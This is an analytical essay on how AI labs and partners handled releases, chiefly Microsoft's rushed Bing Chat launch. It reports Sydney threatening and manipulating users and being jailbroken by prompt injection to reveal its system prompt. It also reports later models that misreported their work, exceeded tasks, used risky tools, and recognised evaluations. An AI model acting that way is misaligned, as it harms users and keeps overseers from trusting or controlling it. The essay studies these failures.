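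thezvi argues that the Indian test did have a lasting effect, because it helped to put the idea of Sydney into the text on which companies train later models. The public launch in 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than the test did, so the test's own contribution was probably small.

Campbell was a witness for Musk, and her criticism of OpenAI went well beyond India. She said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products. By the end of 2024 it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. According to Particle News, she also said that OpenAI sometimes launched products without a full safety review or without its directors' knowledge. Her concession about the risk in India is more persuasive because it ran counter to Musk's case.

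Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, but she said that such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's lawyers had reason to ask, because the lab might have to tolerate some friction over tests if it could only pursue its mission with Microsoft's machines. That excuse is weaker if it could have done the important safety research with far fewer machines.

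### Why either company could go around the board

OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022 so that Microsoft could develop products with it. Once Microsoft could run the model, apparently no technical control stopped its engineers from connecting it to Bing for users in India before the joint board approved it.

A technical lock might have prevented this. For example, Microsoft could have built its servers to accept requests only from its own staff until both companies had entered their approval. Its developers could still have experimented with the model in the meantime. Microsoft controlled the servers, so someone there could have removed the lock, but that would have required a deliberate act and left a record. OpenAI would have needed a similar lock on its own service to cover GPT-4 Turbo.

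Neither company seems to have faced a penalty for bypassing the board. OpenAI could have complained about the Indian test or withheld later models, but either would have been risky because it depended so heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft had little reason to punish OpenAI over GPT-4 Turbo, because it could sell that model too. Members of a joint board have little incentive to enforce its rules when they both earn money from a release.

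A penalty would have had to be automatic to be credible. The contract could have required a company that released an unreviewed model to withdraw it within a day, or barred the company from access to the next model for three months. Barring access would have been expensive for OpenAI too, because it wanted Microsoft to sell its models. Withdrawal would have cost OpenAI much less, and in a small test it would have done little more than delay Microsoft.

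The arrangement also had no reliable way to inform OpenAI's directors. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist investor pressure but needed the company's leaders to keep the directors informed. The directors instead heard the news about India from an employee after a meeting. The leaders who decided what to report also depended on Microsoft and wanted the launches to succeed.

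The joint board could have sent its decisions directly to the directors, along with a list of models that had reached users without a decision. The board might not have known about tests that nobody submitted to it, so Microsoft would have had to report every public test of an OpenAI model, including small ones in a single country. Such a report might not have stopped the test in India, but the directors could have asked what Microsoft had learned from it before Bing Chat reached a much larger public in February 2023.

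## The release of Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. A user in India had complained about the chatbot, known as Sydney, less than three months earlier. Within ten days of the launch, it had threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife. OpenAI had reportedly told Microsoft that the model needed more training. Whether the launch was a case of a partner overruling a careful lab depends partly on how much safety training the model had already had, which neither company has published.

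### From summer 2022 to the launch

According to Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice-president for search and AI, OpenAI shared its successor to GPT-3.5 with Microsoft in summer 2022. Brad Smith put Microsoft's first look at "early last summer". Both dates appear in the press report *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. OpenAI finished training GPT-4's base model in August 2022, so if Smith's date is right, Microsoft first saw an unfinished model, though it could have received newer versions later.

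Microsoft and OpenAI began red-teaming the model together in late summer. *The new Bing* (2023), a Microsoft safety paper last updated that April, explains that the testers worked without added safeguards and tried to make the model give harmful answers. Microsoft then built a product around the model. Bing sent the model each user message along with the recent conversation, the top search results and a system prompt, which Microsoft called the metaprompt. A second group of experts red-teamed this product over many rounds before the launch.

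OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Microsoft was still working on its Bing chatbot. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft a few weeks' notice. Some Microsoft executives disliked the timing, and employees worried that ChatGPT would steal Bing's "thunder", according to an Ars Technica article republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team. Others thought Microsoft could learn from how the public used ChatGPT, which it had ten weeks to do before launching its own chatbot.

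Microsoft was also racing Google, which was preparing a chatbot called Bard. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* points out that Microsoft had much to gain and little to lose, because it had a small share of web search and Google had most of it. AI answers also cost more to produce than ordinary search results, so if users came to expect them, Google's profits would suffer more than Microsoft's. Nadella hoped Google would have to respond, and told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

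A later launch would probably have hurt OpenAI less than Microsoft, because OpenAI had no search engine to defend. A partner that would lose more from a delay prefers an earlier date, even if it takes the risks as seriously as the lab does. Nadella's remarks show that Microsoft wanted to beat Google. Some critics also believe that its managers set a hard deadline to do so, but no public document shows one.

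At the launch, Microsoft wouldn't name the model, saying only that it was more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* guessed the next day that it might be GPT-4. The guess was correct, but people who joined the waiting list had no way to know that they would be using a model OpenAI hadn't yet released.

### Ten days of hostile conversations

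On 8 February, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu used a prompt injection, a message written to override a product's instructions, to make Bing reveal its system prompt and the name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen did the same a day later and posted the result online. When he later asked Bing what it thought of him, it found his post, called him a potential threat and added that "my rules are more important than not harming you".

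Other users hadn't tried to break anything. One asked about cinema times for the new *Avatar* film, and Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and that the film wasn't out yet. Bing also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

Some people enjoyed this. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, called a session with Sydney the most surprising computer experience of its author's life and argued that critics who counted Bing's factual errors were missing the point. Sydney's temper drew attention that a polite chatbot wouldn't have, which matters because it later emerged that Microsoft had designed part of that temper.

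On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, a turn being one question and one answer, and each user to 50 turns a day. It explained that long conversations could confuse the model and lead to a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Bing also started ending conversations when users asked about its feelings, and Microsoft added an instruction telling Bing to end the conversation when it disagreed with a user.

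Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the business unit that included Bing, posted on Twitter that the turn limit was "Not the best way—just the fastest". He soon asked his followers whether to relax it, and 94% of the 64 people who answered wanted more turns. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) quotes the company as saying that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version of this powerful model". By then the waiting list hardly delayed anyone. Microsoft had widened access about a month after the worst conversations, and its most visible fix was the turn limit.

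The repairs made Sydney rarer but didn't remove it. In February 2024, users found prompts that made the same product, by then called Copilot, threaten them and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that people had deliberately bypassed its filters and that nobody using the service as intended would see such answers. This defence was stronger in 2024 than it would have been at the launch, when Roose had brought out Sydney with just a long conversation and some probing questions.

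### OpenAI's reported warning

OpenAI's warning became public in June 2023, when The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had suggested early that year that Microsoft slow down. OpenAI's team had pointed out the risks of launching a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training. Microsoft launched it even though OpenAI had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time.

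The warning closely matched the later failures, but the sources described it only after those failures had happened, and people at OpenAI had an interest in being remembered as having been right. The many accounts of the warning also aren't independent, because Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, Ars Technica and others all summarise the same Wall Street Journal article.

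Neither company denied the reported warning. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* says that Microsoft doesn't comment on "rumors or speculation" and that OpenAI didn't immediately respond. The warning is also plausible, because OpenAI said in March that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, and a company still doing that work would naturally tell its partner that the model wasn't ready.

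OpenAI released its own version five weeks after Bing Chat. If Microsoft had waited for it, Bing would have lost five weeks of attention, and Bard might have arrived first. That loss would have been real, but small compared with the years Microsoft had already spent on its chatbot. Waiting might not have been enough, though, because OpenAI's version would have had to work inside a search engine, with Microsoft's instructions and live web pages added to every conversation.

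"More training" is also ambiguous, and The Wall Street Journal didn't specify what it meant. It could mean that the model had no RLHF, or that it had some and needed more. It might also have referred to supervised fine-tuning, which can reduce bizarre answers too.

### Gwern's hypothesis

In February 2023, before Microsoft confirmed which model Sydney used, the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation for why it was so unlike ChatGPT when both used OpenAI's technology. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, called the idea fascinating and thought it fitted some of his own suspicions.

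Gwern argues that OpenAI and Microsoft were allies who shared as little as possible, and that Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own machines. OpenAI therefore didn't need to hand over ChatGPT's finished training to make Bing work. It could give Microsoft a snapshot, a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Gwern thinks the GPT-4 snapshot came from before any RLHF, because developers usually do RLHF last.

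Microsoft would then have needed its own RLHF, and Gwern doubts that it had the means. OpenAI had spent years collecting human ratings and learning how to train on them, and he suspects it treated both as "crown jewels". RLHF is also hard to get working, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs only a set of good examples and the same kind of training that produced the base model. After ChatGPT's success, a team with about two months left would have chosen supervised fine-tuning because it was less likely to fail.

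On this account, Microsoft trained the snapshot to imitate sample conversations, perhaps including some from its older chatbots. The examples probably contained the name Sydney, which would explain why the model kept using it despite instructions not to. Microsoft then added filters to block obviously violent or illegal answers. The resulting model was very capable and behaved well in ordinary conversations, but it had never learned from ratings of its own replies how to behave in strange conversations.

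The claim about what OpenAI refused to share is the weakest step. The Wall Street Journal reported that most Microsoft employees had no access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models, but that a few teams could see the code and the models' parameters. The Bing team could have been one of them. No one has publicly reported whether OpenAI offered or withheld its rating data.

### How small errors grow in a long conversation

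If Gwern is right about the imitation training, it would explain why Sydney got worse over long conversations. Example conversations are mostly good throughout, so a model that imitates them learns what a polite assistant writes after its own polite replies. In use, the model's replies become part of the text it continues. After one rude reply, the conversation no longer resembles the examples, and the model falls back on what it learned from the web, where one insult tends to follow another.

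Researchers who train robots by imitation call this compounding error, and it can grow quickly. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of turning hostile in each turn while the conversation is still normal, and never calms down afterward, the chance that it has turned hostile by turn n is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% after five turns and 39% after 50. A five-turn conversation would contain 0.15 hostile replies on average and a 50-turn conversation about 11, so ten times as many turns would produce more than 70 times as many hostile replies.

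If the chatbot instead has an 80% chance of recovering in each turn after it turns hostile, the hostile share of its replies settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.8), or about 1.2%, however long the conversation lasts. The two chatbots make a first mistake equally often and differ only in their ability to recover.

RLHF can teach a model to recover because it trains the model on its own replies, including those it writes after a bad start. Gwern observed that ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd exchange, whereas Sydney got wilder. Microsoft's limit of five turns helped at once because it ended conversations before most of the damage occurred, though it didn't change the model's behaviour in any single turn.

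A company can also teach a model to recover from mistakes without RLHF, by letting it make them, having people write the replies it should have given, and adding those replies to the training examples. Researchers who replied to Gwern also noted that an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF and didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. They suspected that Microsoft had done its supervised training poorly. If so, better examples might have prevented much of the trouble, and the absence of RLHF matters less than Gwern thinks.

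### What Microsoft's own people said

Microsoft confirmed only part of Gwern's hypothesis, though he later added a note that it had confirmed the hypothesis. Its statement in March established that Bing ran an early version of GPT-4, which many people had doubted, but didn't mention RLHF or specify how early the version was. Apart from the similar name, the statement gave no reason to connect Bing's model with GPT-4-early, the lightly safeguarded version in OpenAI's system card.

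Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model at Microsoft, gave the fullest description of the safety work in a presentation for the launch. She said Microsoft was partnering with OpenAI to "improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". Most of the rest was about testing. Microsoft had the model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The model then labeled the transcripts, using guidelines written for human experts, so that the team could count failures and test fixes.

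Gwern thought it was a clue that Bird never mentioned reinforcement learning, although it would have been the hardest part of the work. He also thought a model with proper RLHF wouldn't have produced thousands of harmful conversations so easily.

Neither clue is strong. OpenAI uses "fine-tuning" for both supervised training and RLHF, so Bird's phrase could mean either. Her mention of OpenAI also suggests that Microsoft had help, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI kept its methods to itself. In the simulated attacks, the model that played the hostile user didn't need to be the same version that answered, so Microsoft could have used a raw copy to attack a well-trained one.

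The April safety paper doesn't mention RLHF either. It lists filters, the system prompt, search results as a basis for answers, the waiting list and the turn limit. It also says that very long chats could make responses "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". Repetition is a common fault of models with little training beyond the base stage, so this fits Gwern's account.

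Microsoft's April paper doesn't mention RLHF, even though Microsoft was using it in Bing by early March, so the omission can't show that Microsoft wasn't using it earlier. Around 1 March, Bing let users choose between creative, balanced and precise modes. When someone asked Parakhin what the switch changed, he publicly listed several things, including "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft therefore had at least one model with RLHF in Bing about three weeks after the launch.

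Gwern reads the post as a sign that RLHF was new. He reasons that Parakhin wouldn't have listed it as a change if every model had already had it, and that three weeks was long enough for OpenAI to send better versions. But Parakhin may only have meant that the modes used differently trained models, all of which had RLHF. The post is good evidence of how the models were trained as of 1 March, but weak evidence of how they were trained as of 7 February.

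The strongest evidence against Gwern's account came from a late 2023 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, who had spoken to Bird and to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Bird ordered new safeguards after a tester got the model to role-play the grooming of a child. Duhigg wrote that Microsoft used RLHF to build these safeguards. Hundreds of workers asked Microsoft's version of GPT-4 questions and picked the better of two answers, hundreds of thousands of times.

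Gwern acknowledged the conflict. He suggested that Duhigg's sources had mixed up the order of events and that the RLHF came after the launch. He also allowed that he could be wrong, and that Microsoft may have done RLHF before the launch but done it badly. Duhigg gives no dates for the work, so both readings are possible. Duhigg's sources also had reason to stress how careful Microsoft had been.

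Sydney's behavior is also some evidence. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told The Atlantic that GPT-4 fresh from training "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror", and could encourage users who were thinking of harming themselves. OpenAI's Mira Murati recalled that it gave manipulative dating advice. Hundreds of testers then rated its answers, which removed some of this behavior. Sydney's mood swings and declarations of love resemble GPT-4's behavior before that stage more than the behavior of the version OpenAI released.

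This evidence makes it likely that Bing's first model had much less RLHF than OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, and OpenAI's reported warning also supports this. The claim that it had none at all remains a guess. The date of the snapshot and a list of the training Microsoft and OpenAI did on it would settle the question, and both companies presumably still have these records.

### Other explanations for Sydney

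Parakhin blamed a fault in how the model kept track of speakers. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with labels that mark who wrote each part. He said that after several rude messages the model mixed up the labels and began to predict what the user would say next. If the user was arguing, the model continued the argument from the user's side.

This would explain many of the quarrels, and why starting a new conversation fixed them. It explains Roose's conversation less well, because he wasn't declaring his love for the chatbot. It also overlaps with Gwern's account, because a model that loses track of the speaker falls back on continuing the text in the most plausible way, and imitation training alone doesn't teach it to do anything else.

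Search results explain some of the most personal attacks. Bing could threaten von Hagen over his post because it had found it online. Once newspapers had described Sydney's outbursts, Bing could also find those articles before it replied, which made a similar reply more likely. The articles can't have started the problem, however, because the user in India complained in November 2022, before the press had written about Sydney.

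Bing's filters may offer a better explanation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, listed four possibilities that Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, repeated in Communications of the ACM. Microsoft might have released the model without any protection, found a strict filter too annoying for a search engine, switched a filter off during the limited release to learn what could go wrong, or relied on the system prompt instead of a filter and been surprised when it failed.

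Microsoft's safety paper contradicts the first possibility, since it describes filters designed specifically for the chat feature. The last possibility fits best with what Parakhin posted at the time, which was that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and recognised kinds of harm, and that the hostile conversations were "a genuine surprise". The paper's new measurements covered harmful content, attempts to bypass the rules, and claims that the search results didn't support. A filter built around these categories could block instructions for attacking a school, but the categories barely covered a chatbot telling a man that he was unhappily married.

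Marcus added a fifth possibility, that Microsoft had reused the RLHF made for an older model and that it hadn't worked on the new one. He compared this to a DeepMind program that set records at Atari games and then failed at one of them when somebody moved the paddle a few pixels. If small changes can undo reinforcement learning, developers might have to repeat the whole RLHF process for every new model.

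Marcus described RLHF as a module added to a model, but RLHF changes the model's own parameters. A company can still reuse the reward model or the old ratings to train a new model. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers might score a more capable model's answers inaccurately, particularly answers unlike any GPT-3.5 gave. Marcus's idea is therefore technically reasonable, but he offered it as speculation, and nothing published since shows that Microsoft tried this.

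OpenAI may also have supplied a model with some RLHF, and Microsoft may have weakened that training through fine-tuning. Gwern raised this possibility, though he knew of no example at the time. Later experiments found that even harmless fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training. If that happened to Bing, Microsoft would have undone the RLHF without deciding to skip it.

In 2026, Parakhin said in Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition* that his team had deliberately shaped Sydney's character and put a lot of effort into it. He had learned the value of this while working on Alice, a voice assistant, at the Russian technology company Yandex. The team wanted Sydney to be polite but "a little bit on edge", because "that draws people in".

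Parakhin also said that users of the first version, which ran in India on an older model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had already complained that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. If the same fault appeared with two quite different models, part of the cause may have been something Microsoft used with both, such as its example conversations or its instructions. An edgy character is also risky in a model that doesn't recover well from mistakes, since one sharp reply can lead to worse ones. But Parakhin was recalling events several years old at the end of a friendly interview, and designers are usually willing to say they intended the trait that made their product famous.

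Parakhin's recollection also conflicts with his February 2023 statement that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The November 2022 complaint was on Microsoft's own support forum. The Decoder quotes a second user in the same thread, who said the chatbot, which he used from December to early January, had told him, "You are human, and I am bot." It isn't clear when he posted this, but the first complaint came well before the launch. Parakhin probably hadn't seen it, which would mean that Microsoft received the warning but never passed it on to the person in charge.

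### Nadella's defence

Nadella answered his critics in an interview with Wired published on the day of the Wall Street Journal's report. He said Microsoft had to build "a safety harness" before releasing Sydney with GPT-4, so it didn't release it on the day he first saw it. But he argued that a company also has to correct a model's behaviour through real use, which laboratory simulation can't replace. Scott similarly said in the New Yorker that companies have to experiment in public.

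The first half of this is accurate. Microsoft had the model for more than half a year, tested it with OpenAI, built filters and limited who could use it. The second half also has some support. Parakhin reported that most conversations lasted one to three turns, so ordinary use in a small test would rarely have shown what happened after 20 turns. He said the simulated users were less inventive than real ones and "very nice by default". Real users found the problem within days, and Microsoft limited the problem within ten days.

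Nadella's argument justifies some public testing, but it doesn't show that this version was ready for it. Microsoft could have found the fault by paying a few dozen people to argue with Bing for two hours each or talk to it about their marriages. It had also had ten weeks to watch people try to break ChatGPT, and many of them had published their methods. A lonely or suicidal user who meets a manipulative chatbot hasn't agreed to help find its faults, as a laboratory tester has.

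Public testing is also most useful when the company acts on feedback from earlier users. Microsoft had offered a version of Sydney to users in India for years. By Nadella's own reasoning, the complaint from India was the kind of evidence a laboratory couldn't provide.

### Which steps failed

Most of the usual steps between a base model and a product took place before or during the launch. The table lists the most likely fault in each step.

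| Step | What Microsoft or OpenAI did | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuned the model and shaped an edgy personality | Poor or risky examples |
| RLHF | Used it by about 1 March; accounts of the period before the launch conflict | Shortened, or possibly skipped |
| Red-teaming | Tested the model together, then Microsoft tested the product | Too little attention to long, emotional conversations |
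| System prompt | Wrote detailed rules, including one to hide the name Sydney | Users could extract the rules, and the model didn't reliably follow them |
| Content filter | Built new filters for chat | Designed for recognised harms, not for hostility or manipulation |
| Limited release | Used a waiting list and required an account | Worked, but exposed the public to a fault that paid testers could have found |
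| Monitoring | Collected complaints from earlier users | The complaint didn't reach, or didn't influence, those who decided on the launch |

RLHF is the only listed step that may have been left out entirely. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, Microsoft at least shortened the training, because OpenAI asked for more and Microsoft didn't wait for it. The evidence for the faults in testing and monitoring comes from Parakhin's own posts and a public complaint on Microsoft's website, so it doesn't depend on unnamed sources or Gwern's hypothesis.

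OpenAI also bears some responsibility. It had supplied the early model, knew that Microsoft meant to put it in a public product and, by the Wall Street Journal's account, foresaw what would go wrong. Yet the only step it is reported to have taken was to advise Microsoft to go slower. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI could have forbidden the launch through the joint safety board or the contract. Altman and Scott gave a joint interview for the launch, so users had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had doubts about the timing.

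## Cautious partners, hurried labs and withheld models

Sometimes the partner was the cautious company. At other times the lab hurried without any known demand from a partner, or held back a model that its partners could have sold. These cases differ from the launch of Bing Chat, which suggests that the partner presses for an early release and the lab asks for more time.

### Grok 4 on Azure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced its model Grok 4 in early July 2025. Days earlier, its Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network. Microsoft was preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure at the time, and the messages alarmed people inside the company, according to Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*.

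Microsoft red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July, and one of Warren's sources described some of the early reports as "very ugly". Microsoft offers most of OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but it announced no date for Grok 4 and worked on a private preview for a handful of customers.

xAI had a clear reason to want a quick release, because Azure would give it direct access to Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft also had something to gain, since it wanted to be the company that hosts everyone's models. Earlier that year Nadella had hurried his engineers to test and deploy R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. He had then pushed to get Grok 3 onto Azure, and it arrived in time for the first day of Microsoft's developer conference in May. The same chief executive therefore rushed two models, and his company slowed down a third within months.

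The account of the preview rests on unnamed people who spoke to one reporter, and Microsoft refused to give him a statement from a named spokesperson. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) retells his article without adding evidence. Microsoft's later conduct supports part of the account. When it opened Grok 4 to Azure customers generally, later in 2025, the company wrote in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that it had worked with xAI for a month on responsible design and had tested the model for safety. It switched its content filter on by default and warned developers that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model". That warning is unusual in a sales announcement and suggests that somebody was worried.

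The extra testing is well supported, but the post doesn't mention the preview or the red team's findings, so the claim that the results were ugly depends on Warren's source. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also links the slow release to the Hitler messages, but only as a guess.

Microsoft later became less cautious about Musk's models. In August 2026 it offered Grok 4.6 in a public preview, according to a copy of its announcement in Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*. The newer model may have done better in tests, or the scandal may have faded.

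No similar decision by Apple, Amazon or Google appears to be public. They may have made some without announcing them, because a cloud company rarely has to explain why it doesn't list a model.

### ChatGPT's launch

Microsoft had a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and OpenAI's staff had less. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had told employees in mid-November to get a chatbot out quickly, partly because they feared a rival would release one first.

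In this case the lab wanted to move quickly and some people at its partner, Microsoft, wanted to wait, but their reasons had little to do with safety. They were trying to protect Bing, and some of them wanted Microsoft to delay its own chatbot and learn from ChatGPT first, according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, a summary of The Wall Street Journal's 2023 report. If they had won the argument, Bing Chat would have come out later and might have been safer.

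Thurrott is unreliable on the details. He calls the product "ChatGPT 4", which didn't exist that November, and he attributes the wish to learn from ChatGPT to the people worried about it, which Ars Technica's summary of the same report does not. According to both accounts, Microsoft had misgivings and OpenAI launched anyway.

No public account identifies a safety test that OpenAI cut to release ChatGPT. The lack of board oversight is better documented, since Toner says Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the release in advance.

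Microsoft supplied OpenAI's money and computers at the time, but it didn't set the date of ChatGPT's launch. Thurrott repeats the Journal's phrase for this position, "influence without control". A partner can therefore have enormous power over a lab's survival but little say in an ordinary launch. Microsoft could not credibly have threatened to cut off the computers over ChatGPT, because doing so would have wrecked its own plans for Bing.

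### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. One member said OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch.

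A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the work had been squeezed into a single week. The person said this was enough time to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the work had taken nine days and that staff had worked 20-hour days.

The step was shortened rather than skipped, and someone with direct knowledge conceded the main fact. Most of the sources were anonymous, but they agree on who wanted speed and who wanted more time, and both groups worked at OpenAI. No partner is known to have demanded the release date. Microsoft probably knew the date, since it often releases OpenAI's models on the same day, and it had no obvious reason to object.

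A fixed release date can undermine safety testing even if the testers finish on time. If they get a worrying result on the sixth day of seven, they have no time to find out whether the test or the model is at fault. The company then has to cancel a public event on uncertain evidence or explain the result away. With another month, it could run the test again.

### Restricted releases in 2026

By 2026, labs were withholding models from most customers because the models were so good at breaking into computer systems. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft were among the first of these organisations.

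These companies both use and sell Claude. They got the restricted model early and could check their own code with it, but they couldn't offer it to their ordinary customers. A partner that receives early access has less reason to fight a restricted release, and the public record contains no complaint from any of the three. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public but kept Mythos 5 restricted.

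Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in it, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. But Anthropic did restrict the model and lost sales as a result.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way, and Microsoft again took part from the start. Microsoft announced on 3 September 2026 that the model had begun rolling out through a limited-access programme on its Foundry cloud service (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date and includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Microsoft thus got the model on day one and accepted limits on which customers could have it. It isn't public which company drew up those limits or whether the two argued about them.

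### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra, and that the model didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be risky.

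Otherwise the model was an improvement, since it wrote better and kept working longer on complicated tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off between a model that stays within its limits and one that keeps going when a task gets hard. OpenAI could presumably have sold the model. The company hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, so it lost the October launch and some of the training done on top of it, but not the whole investment.

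Jain spoke on the record, so she is a better source than most in this field, but she was describing her own employer's restraint. What OpenAI told its partners is unknown. Microsoft may have had a right to a copy of GPT-6.1 Astra, because its licence covers OpenAI's models until 2032, but there is no sign that it put the model into a product or asked OpenAI to reconsider.

Microsoft soon had new OpenAI models to sell. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

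OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly over how it reported its work to users, and its replacement, GPT-6.2, may have shared that fault. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Without GPT-6.1's results on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was better in this respect or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the problem.

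GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so its good results are less reassuring. thezvi argues that similar scores across successive models can mean OpenAI is doing worse, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

OpenAI tightened some of the restrictions in response to one of its own tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code through recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its engine in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI admits that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI still gave paying ChatGPT users access from the first day and cut Astra's price for developers by 20%.

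SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and that the version with all its safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

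SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, more than double the week OpenAI's own team reportedly had for GPT-4o. That was enough time for OpenAI to fix a fault and for SecureBio to check the fix. However, SecureBio covered only biology, and four days would have been very little time to deal with an unexpected problem in the final report.

### The planned Cursor cut-off

A lab can also withhold its models from one company and keep selling them to everyone else. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide any new ones before then.

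OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers used Astra. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

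The concern about Astra may have been sincere, but the cut-off would have been a weak safety measure. Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own access keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Distillation mostly threatens OpenAI's business, because it helps a competitor catch up. OpenAI was most likely using access as leverage against a rival, with safety as a secondary reason, though it has never described the decision that way.

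OpenAI's decision to pull its models from Cursor gave it limited leverage. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of the tool's traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promptly promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A lab that withdraws its model over a dispute, or over safety, may lose the customers to another lab.

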